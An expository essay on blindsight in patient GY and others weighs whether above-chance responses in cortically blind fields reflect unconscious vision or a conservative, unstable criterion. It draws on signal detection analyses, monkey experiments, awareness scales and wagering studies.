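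In the yes-or-guess result, permission to guess was enough to remove nearly all of GY's bias towards "no", even though his brain damage was the same and the targets were of the same sort. (His reports of awareness also shift with the wording of the question.) A defender of unconscious vision can accept this, since unconscious information would be expected to affect guesses. But the result rules out treating GY's rate of "yes" answers as a direct measure of what his visual system has detected.

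### Still targets and moving targets

For moving bars and moving dots, GY's sensitivity did not differ between the yes-no task and forced choice after the correction. Azzopardi and Cowey accepted that, for these stimuli, a difference in criterion alone could explain the difference between clinical tests and forced choice. This is a large concession, because moving targets are among the stimuli blindsight patients handle best.

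For still targets, GY's forced-choice sensitivity was significantly more than √2 times his yes-no sensitivity. This was not true of the healthy controls. A steady criterion, however conservative, cannot explain the excess, because the analysis already removes the criterion's effect. So something was available to GY when he compared two intervals that was missing or degraded when he judged only one.

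This result discredits an explanation based on a fixed response bias, but it does not by itself show that the extra information available in forced choice is unconscious. A signal can be less useful in one task than in another without being unconscious in either. Many researchers nevertheless take the result as proof that the information is unconscious. Derrien and colleagues, for example, report that it discredits the response-bias account and implies that the information available only in forced choice is not conscious.

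The word "motion" should also be read cautiously, because patients may be detecting mostly flicker and change. In *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* (Azzopardi and Cowey, 2001), three patients could detect movement in every kind of stimulus and could tell which way a single bar was moving. None of them could tell the direction of moving gratings or fields of dots at any speed from 4 to 64 degrees per second. They also could not distinguish dots that all moved together from dots that moved at random. Azzopardi and Cowey warn that experimenters have not always made moving and still targets equally easy for normal eyes to see, so patients may do better with moving targets partly because those targets are stronger stimuli.

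### Two monkeys and a faint target on the good side

The excess might have been peculiar to GY, who had been tested many times, so Yoshida and Isa looked for it in two macaques, T and A, after removing V1 on the left side. Cowey and Stoerig's 1995 experiment had already suggested that monkeys treat targets in the affected field as blanks even when they can locate them. But Cowey and Stoerig had used different displays for the two tasks, run the tasks months apart, and not measured sensitivity separately from bias.

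Yoshida and Isa used the same small, bright, still spot in both tasks, which they ran in the same session. In forced choice, the spot appeared at one of two positions on one side of the screen, and the monkey earned juice by looking at it. In the yes-no task, some trials had no spot, and on those the monkey earned juice by keeping its eyes on the centre for 700 milliseconds. They also ran both tasks in the intact field with the contrast cut from 0.7 to 0.05, to see how the monkeys would do with a target that was merely faint.

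In the first comparison, 30% of the yes-no trials had a spot. The prediction in the table assumes that a monkey either finds the spot or guesses between the two positions. If it finds the spot on a proportion q of forced-choice trials, it is correct on q + (1 − q)/2 of them, so q is twice the proportion correct, minus one.

| | Correct in forced choice | Predicted correct when a spot appears in yes-no | Actually correct |
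|---|---|---|---|
| Affected field, monkey T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Affected field, monkey A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Intact field, faint spot, monkey T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Intact field, faint spot, monkey A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

On about half of the trials with a spot in the affected field, the monkeys behaved as though the screen were blank. Slow decisions do not explain this, because nearly all their eye movements began within 350 milliseconds, which was half the time allowed.

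A high criterion could still explain this, since staying put is usually correct when most trials are blank. Yoshida and Isa therefore varied the proportion of trials with a spot from block to block, which shifted the monkeys' criteria and allowed them to plot ROC curves. They used 6,043 trials from T and 4,452 from A, leaving out the first 20 trials of every block, while the monkey was still adjusting. The distributions for spot and blank trials had unequal widths, so they replaced d′ with Da, which divides the distance between the peaks by the root mean square of the two standard deviations.

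After the √2 correction, both monkeys' sensitivity in the affected field was still much higher in forced choice than in yes-no (Z = 13.2 for T and 8.9 for A), though yes-no sensitivity was well above zero. With the faint spot in the intact field, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two tasks (Z = 0.5 and −1.66). This control matters more than the size of the effect in the affected field because the yes-no task required a monkey to watch two positions at once, which lowers sensitivity a little even in a healthy animal. The monkeys also had to do this with the faint spot, yet forced choice showed no significant advantage there.

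Unlike GY, the monkeys were biased towards "yes" when half the trials had a spot in the affected field. They would move their eyes on a reading that was about twice as likely to have come from a blank as from a spot, although this bias was statistically clear only in monkey T. Yoshida and Isa suggest that monkeys answer to get juice, while GY reports what he experiences, and they note that GY's bias disappeared when he was allowed to guess.

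GY was conservative about moving targets but showed no excess for them, and the monkeys showed the excess without being conservative, so each finding can occur without the other. The criterion account therefore needs more than an explanation of GY's caution to explain the excess.

### Whether √2 is the right yardstick

Phillips's preliminary objection is that the √2 rule itself is doubtful. In 2008, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney reviewed the earlier literature and produced evidence against the rule with their own stimuli. Phillips concludes that the general relationship between the two sensitivities is still an open question, and that it may bear on blindsight.

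Michel and Lau answer that some of the reported failures may come from poor estimates of yes-no sensitivity, because researchers often assume equal widths without checking. They add that the rule did hold in GY's intact field, and for motion in his blind field. This second point is stronger, because the argument only requires the ratio to be the same on both sides of one person's visual field, even if it isn't 1.41. The monkey experiments make that comparison with a still spot on each side. Someone could still claim that the rule fails specifically for signals that survive the loss of V1, but they would have to explain why, which brings back the original problem.

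### A criterion that wanders

The calculation of d′ assumes that the observer keeps the same criterion from one trial to the next. To explain GY's answers, Azzopardi and Cowey (2001) proposed in *Why is blindsight blind?* that GY's criterion for still targets varies between trials, which researchers call criterion jitter.

The effect on the measurements is simple to derive. Let each reading have a standard deviation of 1, and let the criterion vary around its average c with a standard deviation σ. The observer says "yes" when the reading minus the criterion is above zero. That difference contains both kinds of variation, so its variance is 1 + σ². The hit rate and false-alarm rate are then

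H = Φ[(d′/2 − c) / √(1 + σ²)]

F = Φ[(−d′/2 − c) / √(1 + σ²)]

and the sensitivity that an experimenter would calculate from them is

z(H) − z(F) = d′ / √(1 + σ²)

If the true d′ is 1.5 and σ = 1, the measured d′ is 1.5 / √2, or about 1.06. Forced choice needs no criterion, so jitter does not affect it. The table shows an observer with a true d′ of 1.5 and an average criterion of 2.

| σ | "Yes" to targets | "Yes" to blanks | Measured yes-no d′ | Forced-choice sensitivity ÷ yes-no sensitivity | Correct with two intervals |
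|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.3% | 1.50 | 1.41 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.7% | 1.34 | 1.58 | 86% |
| 1 | 19% | 2.6% | 1.06 | 2.00 | 86% |
| 2 | 29% | 11% | 0.67 | 3.16 | 86% |

Jitter therefore produces the pattern in GY's results for still targets from a single signal. Using an ROC curve doesn't avoid this problem, because the whole curve flattens if all the boundaries between an observer's ratings vary together. Jitter also makes people look less cautious than they are, since the measured criterion shrinks by the same factor. An observer with σ = 1 and a measured criterion of 1.87 would have an average criterion of about 2.6.

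The ratio in the table does not depend on d′, so a stronger signal from moving targets would not change it on its own. If jitter explains why GY's results differ between still and moving targets, his criterion must have been steadier for the moving ones, relative to the noise.

But a second, hidden signal fits equally well. Suppose that GY's yes-no answers rest on a conscious signal with a d′ of 1.06, and that forced choice adds an independent unconscious signal of the same strength. The d′ values of independent signals combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the forced-choice d′ is √(1.06² + 1.06²), or 1.5. Both the yes-no and forced-choice sensitivities then match those of the observer with σ = 1. To tell these possibilities apart, we have to look at the order in which GY gave his answers.

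### What one answer did to the next

Azzopardi and Cowey looked for such an effect of order and found that, for some stimuli, GY's answer on one trial influenced his answer on the next.

They interpreted this using Michel Treisman and Thomas Williams's 1984 theory that two processes keep adjusting a person's criterion. One tracks what is likely to be there. Things that were present a moment ago are usually still present, so after a "yes" the criterion drops a little, which makes another "yes" more likely. The other stabilizes the criterion by keeping it near the middle of recent readings. In a healthy observer the two balance. According to Phillips, the dependencies in GY's answers were what one would expect if the two processes were out of balance. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that his tracking was poor and his stabilization noisy or prone to overcorrect.

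This is evidence for jitter, and the hidden-signal account does not predict it. But healthy people's answers also depend on their previous answers, so a dependency is not abnormal by itself, and it must be large enough to explain the missing sensitivity. If the criterion followed the average of the last 20 readings, with targets on half the trials, σ would be about 0.28 and a d′ of 1.5 would fall only to 1.44. For d′ to fall to about 1.06, the criterion would have to follow only the last one or two readings. A direct test would use each answer to predict where the criterion stood on the next trial, correct for the movement, and measure how much of the missing sensitivity returns. If this kind of jitter is the full explanation, nearly all of the missing sensitivity should return.

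### Why the criterion would wander

Phillips completes the criterion account by adding jitter. On this account, GY's criterion is high, and for still targets it also keeps changing. Every theory of detection already includes a criterion and jitter, whereas the usual account adds a second, unconscious signal.

Phillips also offers a reason for the instability. A stable criterion depends on a large stock of past readings, including old ones, and a patient who relies on his good side in everyday life never builds up that stock for the blind side. On this view, GY has trouble judging the information from his blind field partly because he has gone years without using it, and the information being unconscious is not why he doesn't use it. The idea that people draw on such a stock comes from the same line of theory as the two balancing processes, but Phillips calls his application of it to blindsight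 speculative.

Michel and Lau accept that there may be jitter but deny that this makes the result trivial, since something has to cause the jitter. They object that a lack of past readings should affect the whole blind field, yet GY's results for motion were normal. Phillips could reply that GY makes more use of motion than of still things in daily life and so has more past readings of motion. Michel and Lau allow that this is possible but know of no evidence for it.

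The monkey results are a problem for Phillips's idea that disuse is to blame. T was tested 16 to 18 months after surgery and A after about two years, and both had practised looking at still spots in the affected field, for juice, over much of that time. They should therefore have had a stock of past readings from such spots, yet they still showed the excess. GY had also been taking part in vision experiments since his early twenties. Phillips might answer that variety matters rather than the number of trials, or that brain damage makes the stored readings themselves noisy, which was one of Azzopardi and Cowey's suggestions. The second answer seems better, but accepting it means giving up disuse as the explanation.

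Michel and Lau suggest that the criterion varies *because* the experience is missing. People normally base their answers on what they see, so "yes" means roughly "I saw it". A patient who sees nothing when a still target appears can't do this, so he tries one rule for answering and then another, and the experimenter records the changes as jitter. GY does sometimes report awareness of motion in his blind field, and his criterion seems to have been steady for motion.

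This explanation relies on a perceptual criterion, a threshold for experience itself. In support of such a threshold, Michel and Lau note that neurons that respond to elephants presumably fire occasionally when no elephant is present, yet nobody has a faint experience of an elephant each time. They also cite experiments in which interfering with the visual system shifted the measured criterion, c. In 2019, Jin and Glickfeld altered the activity of V1 neurons in mice and made the animals more or less willing to respond, with little effect on sensitivity. They switched the interference on and off unpredictably, too fast for the mice to have changed their policy. So c can shift without a change in what the observer is prepared to say. But these experiments do not show that the mice experienced more or less, because the mice reported by choosing whether to respond.

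The missing anchor also raises a problem. Michel and Lau say that a patient's response criterion normally sits close to his high perceptual criterion, and that it becomes unstable when an experimenter gets him to lower it. But GY had hardly lowered it in the yes-no task, where he said no to about nine targets in ten, if his d′ was near 1. He moved furthest from a conservative criterion in the yes-or-guess task, where his bias almost disappeared. If distance from the anchor makes the criterion unstable, his answers to still targets should have been noisier in that task than in the yes-no task, and his measured sensitivity lower. Phillips's account gives no reason to expect a difference in that direction, so this comparison could favour one account over the other before anyone settles what GY experiences.

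## When the question or the answer scale changes

GY's bias towards "no" almost disappeared when he was allowed to guess, but this shows only that his guesses changed. According to the criterion account, he has weak conscious vision that he doesn't report because his criterion is high, so he should acknowledge it when an experimenter asks in a way that lowers the criterion. If the blind field gives him no experience, new wording should not produce one.

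### "See" and "aware"

GY's right visual field mapped as nearly empty when he was told to press a key when he *saw* something. Stoerig and Barth also ran the test with the same patches but told him to press when he was *aware* of something. Phillips reports that GY then pressed for patches across large parts of the region that had looked blind. Weiskrantz described a similar change in another patient, EY, in 1980. EY was "densely blind" when he had to report seeing a light, but his visual field was "practically full" when he only had to report being aware of something.

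Phillips thinks the second instruction lowered GY's criterion, because "see" calls for stronger evidence than "aware". But new wording can also change the criterion content, meaning the aspect of an experience that a person consults to answer. Michel and Lau favour an explanation from Cowey that doesn't require visual experience. Patients may have learned that certain bodily effects, such as a small eye movement, tend to follow a stimulus. GY could then know that something had appeared without seeing it.

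Blank trials would help separate these explanations. If an observer with a d′ of 1.5 lowers his criterion from 2 to 0.5, he says "yes" to 60% of targets instead of 11%, but also to 11% of blanks instead of 0.3%. His d′ stays the same, whereas it would probably change if he switched to a different source of evidence, such as his eye movements. The two maps of GY's field show only his responses to patches, so they can't distinguish between the explanations.

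Stoerig and Barth also looked for a display in GY's sighted field that resembled what he experienced in the blind one. For a moving bar in the blind field, he accepted a faint moving texture as a match, and he judged direction and orientation about equally well in the two displays. Cowey's explanation does not easily account for this match, because there is no obvious reason why a felt eye movement should resemble a texture. But Michel and Lau point out that no match could be found for still stimuli. Whenever GY could see the display in his sighted field, he called it "visual" and rejected it. The evidence for conscious vision is therefore better for moving stimuli than for still ones, as it was in the comparison of yes-no answers with forced choice.

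### Telling GY where to look

Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1997) changed what GY knew without changing the stimulus. In one condition of their two-interval experiment with flashing black discs, they told him where the discs would appear. According to Phillips, GY then chose the correct interval on 98% of trials at one location and 97% at another, and reported awareness on 65% and 62% of trials respectively. He said he was "seeing a lot", although he had denied being aware of the same discs in other conditions.

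A single signal can produce these figures. An observer who scores 98%, and so has a d′ of 2.9, would report awareness on 65% of trials if his criterion were about 1.1. With the criterion of 1.87 that Azzopardi and Cowey measured in GY, he would report it on about 34%. However, knowing where to look also lets a person attend there, which can improve sensitivity, so more than the criterion may have changed.

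GY still reported no awareness on more than a third of the trials. Even if he made all his errors on those trials, he was right on at least 92% of them. A single signal would produce roughly this result, but a defender of unconscious vision would also expect high accuracy on those trials.

### Fifty trials at a time

Zeki and ffytche (1998) had GY judge the direction of a moving stimulus at various contrasts and say on every trial whether he had been aware of it. They plotted his reports against his accuracy in blocks of 50 trials and compared the results with a model in which GY is right whenever he is aware and otherwise guesses between two directions. If he is aware on a proportion a of trials, he should be correct on a + (1 − a)/2 of all trials, so with awareness on 60% of trials he should score 80%.

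Phillips emphasises that in most blocks GY either reported no awareness and scored at chance, or reported awareness and scored correspondingly better. Only one cluster of blocks looked like classic blindsight, with no reported awareness and accuracy well above chance. Phillips concludes that GY's reports and choices both depend on the same conscious signal. But the correlation between reported awareness and accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because higher contrast could strengthen both a conscious signal and an unconscious one.

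The model also complicates the criterion account. A very cautious observer should score higher than the model predicts, because the readings he doesn't acknowledge still help him choose. So where GY often reported awareness and scored about as the model predicts, his criterion cannot have been very high. It must have been much higher in the cluster that looked like blindsight, and Phillips needs to explain the difference.

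When shown low-contrast stimuli, GY remarked that his awareness score ought to be "minus one or minus two". Phillips argues that unawareness has no degrees, so some of what GY called unawareness must have been very dim awareness. But GY may only have meant that he was more certain on some trials than on others that he had seen nothing. A scale with more than two answers seems a better test for dim awareness than this remark.

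### Four answers instead of two

Ramsøy and Overgaard developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale in 2004 by asking healthy people to describe how clearly they saw briefly flashed shapes. It has four answers: "not seen", "weak glimpse" (something was there, but I had no idea what), "almost clear image" (I think I know what it was) and "clear image".

In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues used the scale with GR, a 31-year-old woman who had lost the upper right quarter of her visual field after a haemorrhage. On each trial, a triangle, circle or square appeared, and GR said which it was. In one experiment she also said whether she had seen it, and in the next she rated how clearly she had seen it on the four-point scale. These are her answers for the blind region.

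| GR's answer | Trials | Correct shape |
|---|---|---|
| *Two answers* | | |
| Seen | 7 | 6 |
| Not seen | 26 | 12 |
| *Four answers* | | |
| Clear image | 7 | 7 |
| Almost clear image | 11 | 8 |
| Weak glimpse | 12 | 3 |
| Not seen | 3 | 0 |

GR named 18 of 33 shapes correctly in both experiments, so the new scale didn't change her accuracy. She said "seen" seven times in the first and "clear image" seven times in the second. Overgaard and colleagues infer that she set her threshold for "seen" too high when she had only two answers to choose from, as the criterion account predicts.

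GR may not have had blindsight, though. She was right on 12 of the 26 "not seen" trials. Guessing among three shapes would give about 9 correct answers on average, and 12 or more roughly one time in eight. The shapes also appeared at 11 places and for three durations. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, point out that her "unseen" shapes may have been the briefest ones, or those in the worst parts of her visual field.

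The wording of the scale is also a problem. "I think I know what was shown" describes confidence in an answer, so someone with a good hunch and no image might choose it. GR's weak glimpses are closer to the faint experience Phillips has in mind, but she was right on 3 of those 12 trials, slightly worse than guessing.

Mazzi and colleagues ran a larger version with SL, a 45-year-old woman who had lost her entire left V1 to a stroke. She judged five features, with 320 trials for each. In the first experiment, she said whether she had perceived the feature or guessed. In the second, she rated the clarity of her experience on the four-point scale, which the experimenters had discussed with her at length beforehand. A fifth of the trials in the second experiment were blank. The table leaves out these blanks and some deliberately difficult stimuli.

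| Feature | "Guessed" (two answers) | Correct when "guessed" | At least a glimpse (four answers) | Correct with at least a glimpse | Correct with "no experience" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 99% | 57% | 61% | 53% | 55% |
| Red or green | 99% | 60% | 58% | 51% | 50% |
| Light or dark grey | 56% | 61% | 99% | 72% | too few trials |
| Direction of a grating | 98% | 53% | 40% | 48% | 53% |
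| Direction of a bar | 90% | 55% | 67% | 51% | 47% |

On average, SL acknowledged awareness on 11% of trials when she had two possible answers and on 65% when she had four. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that she has degraded conscious vision, and Phillips cites the result in support of his view. Michel and Lau object that in the second experiment SL performed at chance on four of the five features, although she often reported awareness. Her awareness therefore seems to have had little to do with the features she was judging.

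The objection is right, and the experiment has another weakness. SL's accuracy for colour fell from 60% to about 51%, so by the second experiment she was no longer guessing successfully and awareness had nothing to explain. Light and dark grey were the only stimuli she could still tell apart, and she reported no experience on about 3 of those 320 trials, too few to show whether her ability would have survived without awareness.

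The question changed along with the scale. SL could truthfully say both that she had guessed a colour and that she had glimpsed something. In the orientation session she reported a glimpse on 61% of the trials with a stimulus but only about 1% of the blanks, which gives a d′ of 2.5 for detecting the stimulus. She could barely tell which way it was oriented. This is almost the reverse of GY's condition, and it suggests that her glimpses were real but carried little information about the stimulus. Her criterion was conservative, at about 1, even with four answers to choose from. The first experiment had no blanks, so there is no earlier criterion to compare it with.

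### Whether a vague feeling is enough

Michel and Lau generalise this objection. They argue that a vague sense that something happened can't explain how a patient tells red from green, because the sense is the same whichever colour appears. If the patient's experience doesn't represent the feature being judged, something unconscious must be guiding the choice.

Phillips's answer relies on experiments by Alexander and Cowey (2010) with GY and another patient, MS. In one, the patients had to say which quarter of the visual field held a stimulus. MS did well with sharp-edged stimuli but fell to chance with blurred ones of comparable brightness or contrast. GY did worse with the blurred stimuli but stayed above chance. In another experiment, GY had to say whether a coloured patch was there. He did well when the patch had sharp edges or appeared suddenly. When it was blurred and came on gradually,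 he could detect it if it was blue but not if it was red or green.

GY needed a sudden onset to tell a blurred red patch from a green one, as he had with red and blue. He explained that red gave him a stronger feeling than green, whereas DB had earlier described a stronger feeling for green. Alexander and Cowey concluded that blindsight is limited to detecting "events" that differ in subjective salience.

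This is a good answer to the claim that a featureless feeling is useless. To be useful, the feeling doesn't have to represent red if it is usually stronger for red and GY has learned to say "red" when it is strong. This explanation can also be tested, because changing the brightness of the colours should confuse him if he relies on the strength of the feeling. He could tell blue from yellow, but fell to chance when the yellow was much brighter. He could still tell red from green after the experimenters dimmed the green, so brightness alone does not determine the strength of the feeling.

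Salience works well as an explanation when two stimuli differ in strength, but two bars of equal contrast that move in opposite directions should stand out equally. GY might notice where a bar appears and where it vanishes, and Stoerig and Barth suggest that these onsets and offsets could be enough to judge direction. But then his experience has to include locations as well as a bare feeling. Phillips accepts that salience can't easily explain everything DB could do.

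The experiments also don't show that the signal is conscious, since an unconscious process might need sharp edges and sudden onsets too. Phillips cites better evidence from a patient called CS, who lost both accuracy and reported awareness when blurred stimuli appeared and disappeared gradually. We would expect this if the same signal supports both.

Brogaard and Gatzia accept that GY consciously feels something happen, but still conclude that he perceives colour unconsciously. They compare him to someone at a football match who sees blue and yellow face paint and infers that the fans wearing it are Swedish, but doesn't see them *as* Swedish. In the same way, GY feels an event and infers its colour. They may be right about colour, but accepting that he feels the event gives up much of the usual account. A patient who consciously feels a stimulus arrive has something to act on, even if he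 can't experience its colour. If he does nothing about it at home, complete unawareness cannot be the reason.

### Asking for the wrong answer

If GY can use such a feeling, he should be able to do the opposite of what it suggests when asked. Persaud and Cowey (2008) tested this by showing a grating in the upper or lower quarter of his blind field and asking him to name the quarter where it was *not*. Phillips reports that at high contrast, GY wrongly named the grating's actual location on 62% of trials, compared with 64% when he was asked where it *was*. In his sighted field, higher contrast improved his answers under both instructions. Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information from the blind field was unconscious, since otherwise GY would have used it to avoid naming the grating's location.

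Phillips suggests that GY followed a rule of choosing the likelier location as usual, and switching only if he saw the grating. With a high criterion, he would almost never switch, which produces the result. But the rule is a poor one, because GY could have chosen the location with the *weaker* signal, which needs no criterion and would have made him right about 64% of the time. Phillips has to assume that GY missed this easier method. The usual account doesn't explain the failure well either. If unconscious information can guide a slow, deliberate choice of one location, it is unclear why it can't guide the choice of the other.

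### Type 1 and type 2 blindsight

Weiskrantz accounted for reports of awareness by distinguishing two types of blindsight. In type 1, the patient responds accurately but reports no awareness of any kind. In type 2, the patient feels that something happened but, according to Weiskrantz, does not see it. Some writers apply the terms to different kinds of patient, but Phillips notes that the same patient can show type 1 on one trial and type 2 on the next, as GY does.

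ffytche and Zeki call this "a changing of the goal posts". Blindsight became famous as vision without awareness. When patients began to report awareness, the definition widened to include them, so such reports no longer counted against it. The distinction does leave one prediction open to test, which is that the feeling is never visual. GY's remarks fit this poorly. He has described moving stimuli as a black shadow on a black background and flashed ones as a dark shadow or sometimes a bright flash, and Barbur and colleagues reported in 1993 that he said he saw movement.

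Michel and Lau reply that true blindsight is rare and that these rare cases are the ones that need explaining. They accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast, and rest their argument on faint, still or slow ones. This is reasonable, because a single well-established case of accurate responses without any experience would show that unconscious vision exists. But it also means that type 2 trials are not evidence for unconscious vision. And since patients can call faint awareness "unseen" when they have only two answers, how convincing a type 1 trial is depends on how they were asked about their awareness.

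Some patients show a different pattern. In *Making sense of blindsense* (2020), Garric, Caetta and colleagues defend their results from eight stroke patients, whom they tested with forced choice and a new awareness scale. As Derrien and colleagues describe it, the scale has five answers, including "I felt something" as a step below "I saw something". Half the patients could accurately report feeling a stimulus but were at chance in forced choice. The researchers call this "blindsense", and it remains controversial. If it is real, patients can have a feeling in the blind field that doesn't help them guess, much like SL's glimpses.

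### Why GY might be so cautious

If GY does have conscious vision in his blind field, Phillips thinks he denies it so often mainly because the experience is odd. It has no colour, shape or objects, so GY may not count it as seeing. If "something" means an object, he is right to say he doesn't see something. He may also notice an event without knowing where it was, and assume it was on his good side.

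Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that boredom explained Zeki and ffytche's puzzling cluster. GY had to complete hundreds of trials, and in some blocks he may have given up and kept answering "unaware". Robert Kentridge proposed instead that GY was trying to work out what the experimenters expected in each block.

Phillips adds that GY has an unusual stake in the answer. He has thought of himself as blind on the right since childhood and has been a research participant for decades. He reads papers about himself, flies to laboratories around the world and appears in documentaries. His fame and some of the work of the scientists he knows depend on the idea that he responds without awareness. ffytche and Zeki report that he first described his experience in visual terms and only later called it a "feeling". He may have picked up the accepted description from researchers. But he has also said that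 the "shadow" was only ever a metaphor. If so, he was correcting his earlier wording.

Michel and Lau doubt that any of these causes is selective enough. Tiredness should affect both sides of the visual field in the same session. Expectations might make GY cautious about the blind side, but his reported awareness also changes *within* the blind field with the contrast, speed or location of a stimulus, without a matching change in accuracy. They ask why a disc should seem more "visual" in one place than in another. They also cite evidence that healthy people find it hard to keep separate criteria for different locations, or to change a criterion quickly.

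The oddness of the experience is the most convincing of these causes, because it could differ between the sighted and blind fields and would explain why "aware" gets more presses than "see". It would also apply to GR, who was only weeks into her rehabilitation when she reserved "seen" for clear images, and who had no research career to protect. The evidence from healthy people is less of a problem here than it seems, since they were not comparing ordinary vision with something they could hardly describe. But if oddness is also to explain the changes within the blind field, Phillips needs an independent way to tell which stimuli seem odd to GY. Otherwise he can only infer the oddness from the denials it is meant to explain.

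GY may also be more cautious than most. ffytche and Zeki described two other patients with V1 damage, GN and FB, who almost always said confidently that they saw things in the blind field and could draw them. From their data, Phillips roughly estimates criteria of 0.3 and 0.4, both far below GY's.

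## Betting on one's own guesses: GY and healthy observers

If GY denies seeing mainly because the experience is so odd, he should be more forthcoming when nobody uses the words "see" or "aware". In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey avoided both words by asking him to guess as usual and then bet money on his guess. Bets measure trust directly, so they also bear on the idea that patients ignore the blind field because they do not trust the information they get from it.

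Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two reasons for having people bet instead of asking them how aware or confident they are. People who are unsure or embarrassed may not report something they half know, and money gives them a reason to use that knowledge. They may also disagree about what "aware" or a confidence of 8 out of 10 means, whereas anyone can place a bet.

### The stakes GY chose

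On each trial, GY said whether a small, faint grating was present in his blind field. He then staked either £1 or 50p, which he won if he was right and lost if he was wrong. According to Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, he was right on 70% of trials but chose the higher stake after only 48% of his correct answers. When he was aware of a stimulus, he bet high. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey concluded that without awareness, he did not know when his answers were correct.

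These bets cost GY money. A person who is right 70% of the time and always stakes £1 wins an average of 40p a trial, while one who tosses a coin to choose the stake wins 30p. To earn the extra 10p, GY only had to believe that he was right more often than not and bet accordingly, without knowing which of his answers were right. His bets therefore seem at first to show simple distrust of the blind field.

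Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher suggested loss aversion instead, because people often mind losing a sum more than they enjoy winning it. Suppose that a loss weighs λ times as heavily with GY as an equal gain. Raising the stake is then worthwhile only if his chance of being right, p, satisfies

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, he should raise the stake whenever he is more likely to be right than wrong. With λ = 2, he should do so only when he is more than two-thirds sure.

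Loss aversion can produce GY's figure without any hidden information. Take an observer who is right 70% of the time, favours neither answer, and uses one signal for both the answer and the stake. If his loss aversion, λ, is 2.7, he stakes £1 after 48% of his correct answers, as GY did. Colin Clifford and colleagues made a similar point with their own model. Persaud replies that if GY used the same information twice, he used it profitably for the answers and unprofitably for the stakes, which is hard to explain unless he was unaware. But GY only has to pick the likelier alternative to answer, whereas to raise the stake he needs it to be likelier by a margin that depends on how much he hates losing.

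The bets after wrong answers are more informative than the 48%. Someone who cannot tell his right answers from his wrong ones stakes £1 equally often after both, while the loss-averse observer in this example stakes it after only 23% of his errors. Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is* reports that GY chose the high wager about half the time, almost at random, which suggests that he couldn't tell which answers were right. But "about half" may be too rough to distinguish him from the loss-averse observer, who would bet high on 41% of all trials.

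According to *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, changing only the size of the wagers also changes the share of correct answers that people bet on, so the same person can look more or less aware. Zoltan Dienes and Anil Seth tried to remove the effect of loss aversion by letting people choose between a payment that depended on their answer and one that depended on a random process, with nothing to lose in either case. They used a task in which people learn hidden rules for strings of letters. Risk-averse people staked less in ordinary wagering, but risk aversion did not affect the no-loss choice. Even when people chose the random process, their answers were better than chance. So loss aversion distorts bets, but people also undervalue their own answers for other reasons.

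Persaud, McLeod and Cowey found a similar reluctance to bet high in healthy people doing a letter-string task. Participants were right 81% of the time but bet high after only 45% of their correct answers, compared with 32% of their wrong ones. In a card game, people started to favour the winning decks well before they bet heavily on them, but this delay disappeared when the experimenters questioned them about the decks every tenth trial. People with normal vision can therefore fail to bet heavily on good choices.

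### Knowing which answers are good

GY's 48% depends both on how readily he makes the larger bet and on whether he makes it on correct answers. Suppose three people, Anna, Ben and Clara, each say 400 times whether a shape was at the top or bottom of a screen. Each is right 300 times, and each bets £1 on 200 answers and 50p on the other 200.

| | £1, right | £1, wrong | 50p, right | 50p, wrong | Winnings | meta-d′ |
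|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 174 | 26 | 126 | 74 | £174 | 1.35 |
| Ben | 162 | 38 | 138 | 62 | £162 | 0.67 |
| Clara | 150 | 50 | 150 | 50 | £150 | 0 |

All three are equally accurate and equally willing to bet. But Anna is right more often when she bets £1 (87%) than when she bets 50p (63%), so she has good metacognitive sensitivity. Clara is right on 75% of both kinds of bet, so she has none.

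The last column gives meta-d′, a measure from Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. It is the d′ that a person would need to produce the observed bets if the bets used all the evidence behind the answers. Someone who is right 75% of the time in this task and favours neither answer has a d′ of 1.35. Anna's bets are as good as that d′ allows, so her meta-d′ is also 1.35. Ben's meta-d′ is 0.67, which means that his bets reflect about half the sensitivity behind his answers. Maniscalco and Lau introduced the measure because earlier ones also changed with a person's accuracy and bias.

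Somebody who stakes £1 on every answer wins £200, more than Anna, without having any idea which answers are right. This is a flaw in wagering experiments, and Phillips raises it against Persaud's experiments with GY. Because the best strategy is always to bet high, a person could bet perfectly with no metacognitive sensitivity, or badly despite having plenty of it.

A meta-d′ below d′ is also normal. Maniscalco and Lau found it in healthy people and gave four possible explanations: an unconscious signal, evidence that fades between the answer and the confidence judgment, extra noise, or a shifting criterion for being confident. PsyPost (2014) describes the opposite pattern, which the researchers called "blind insight": people performed at chance but were still more confident when they happened to be right. The useful comparison for GY is therefore between his blind and sighted fields.

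### Equal accuracy and equal bets on both sides

In *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*, Persaud, Davidson and colleagues (2011) made that comparison while scanning GY's brain. They showed him horizontal and vertical bars, and he had to say whether the horizontal ones were on top. They used much fainter bars in his sighted field, and according to Discover he was right about 75% of the time in both fields.

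Michel and Lau report that GY said he was aware of the stimulus on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind field. He was just as willing to bet on his answers in the blind field, but those bets followed his accuracy less closely.

GY's overall trust in the blind field was therefore not low in this experiment. He may have learned from decades of testing that his guesses tend to be right. But he did not know which guesses were good. This result does not fit the simple account that patients ignore the blind field because they think it useless, although the bets from 2007 fit that account better.

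Phillips objects that the measures in both experiments mix metacognitive sensitivity with bias, so GY's poor bets may reflect loss aversion or a poor strategy. Michel and Lau reply that he bet high equally often on both sides, so he was no more loss-averse in the blind field and did not follow a different overall strategy there. This reply is strong because loss aversion would make Anna, one of the imagined bettors, withdraw £1 bets from right and wrong answers alike. It would not make her move bets from right answers to wrong ones, which is how Ben differs from her. A preference for answering "top" on one side could still distort the comparison. Meta-d′ would correct for this, but GY did the experiment before Maniscalco and Lau had published the measure.

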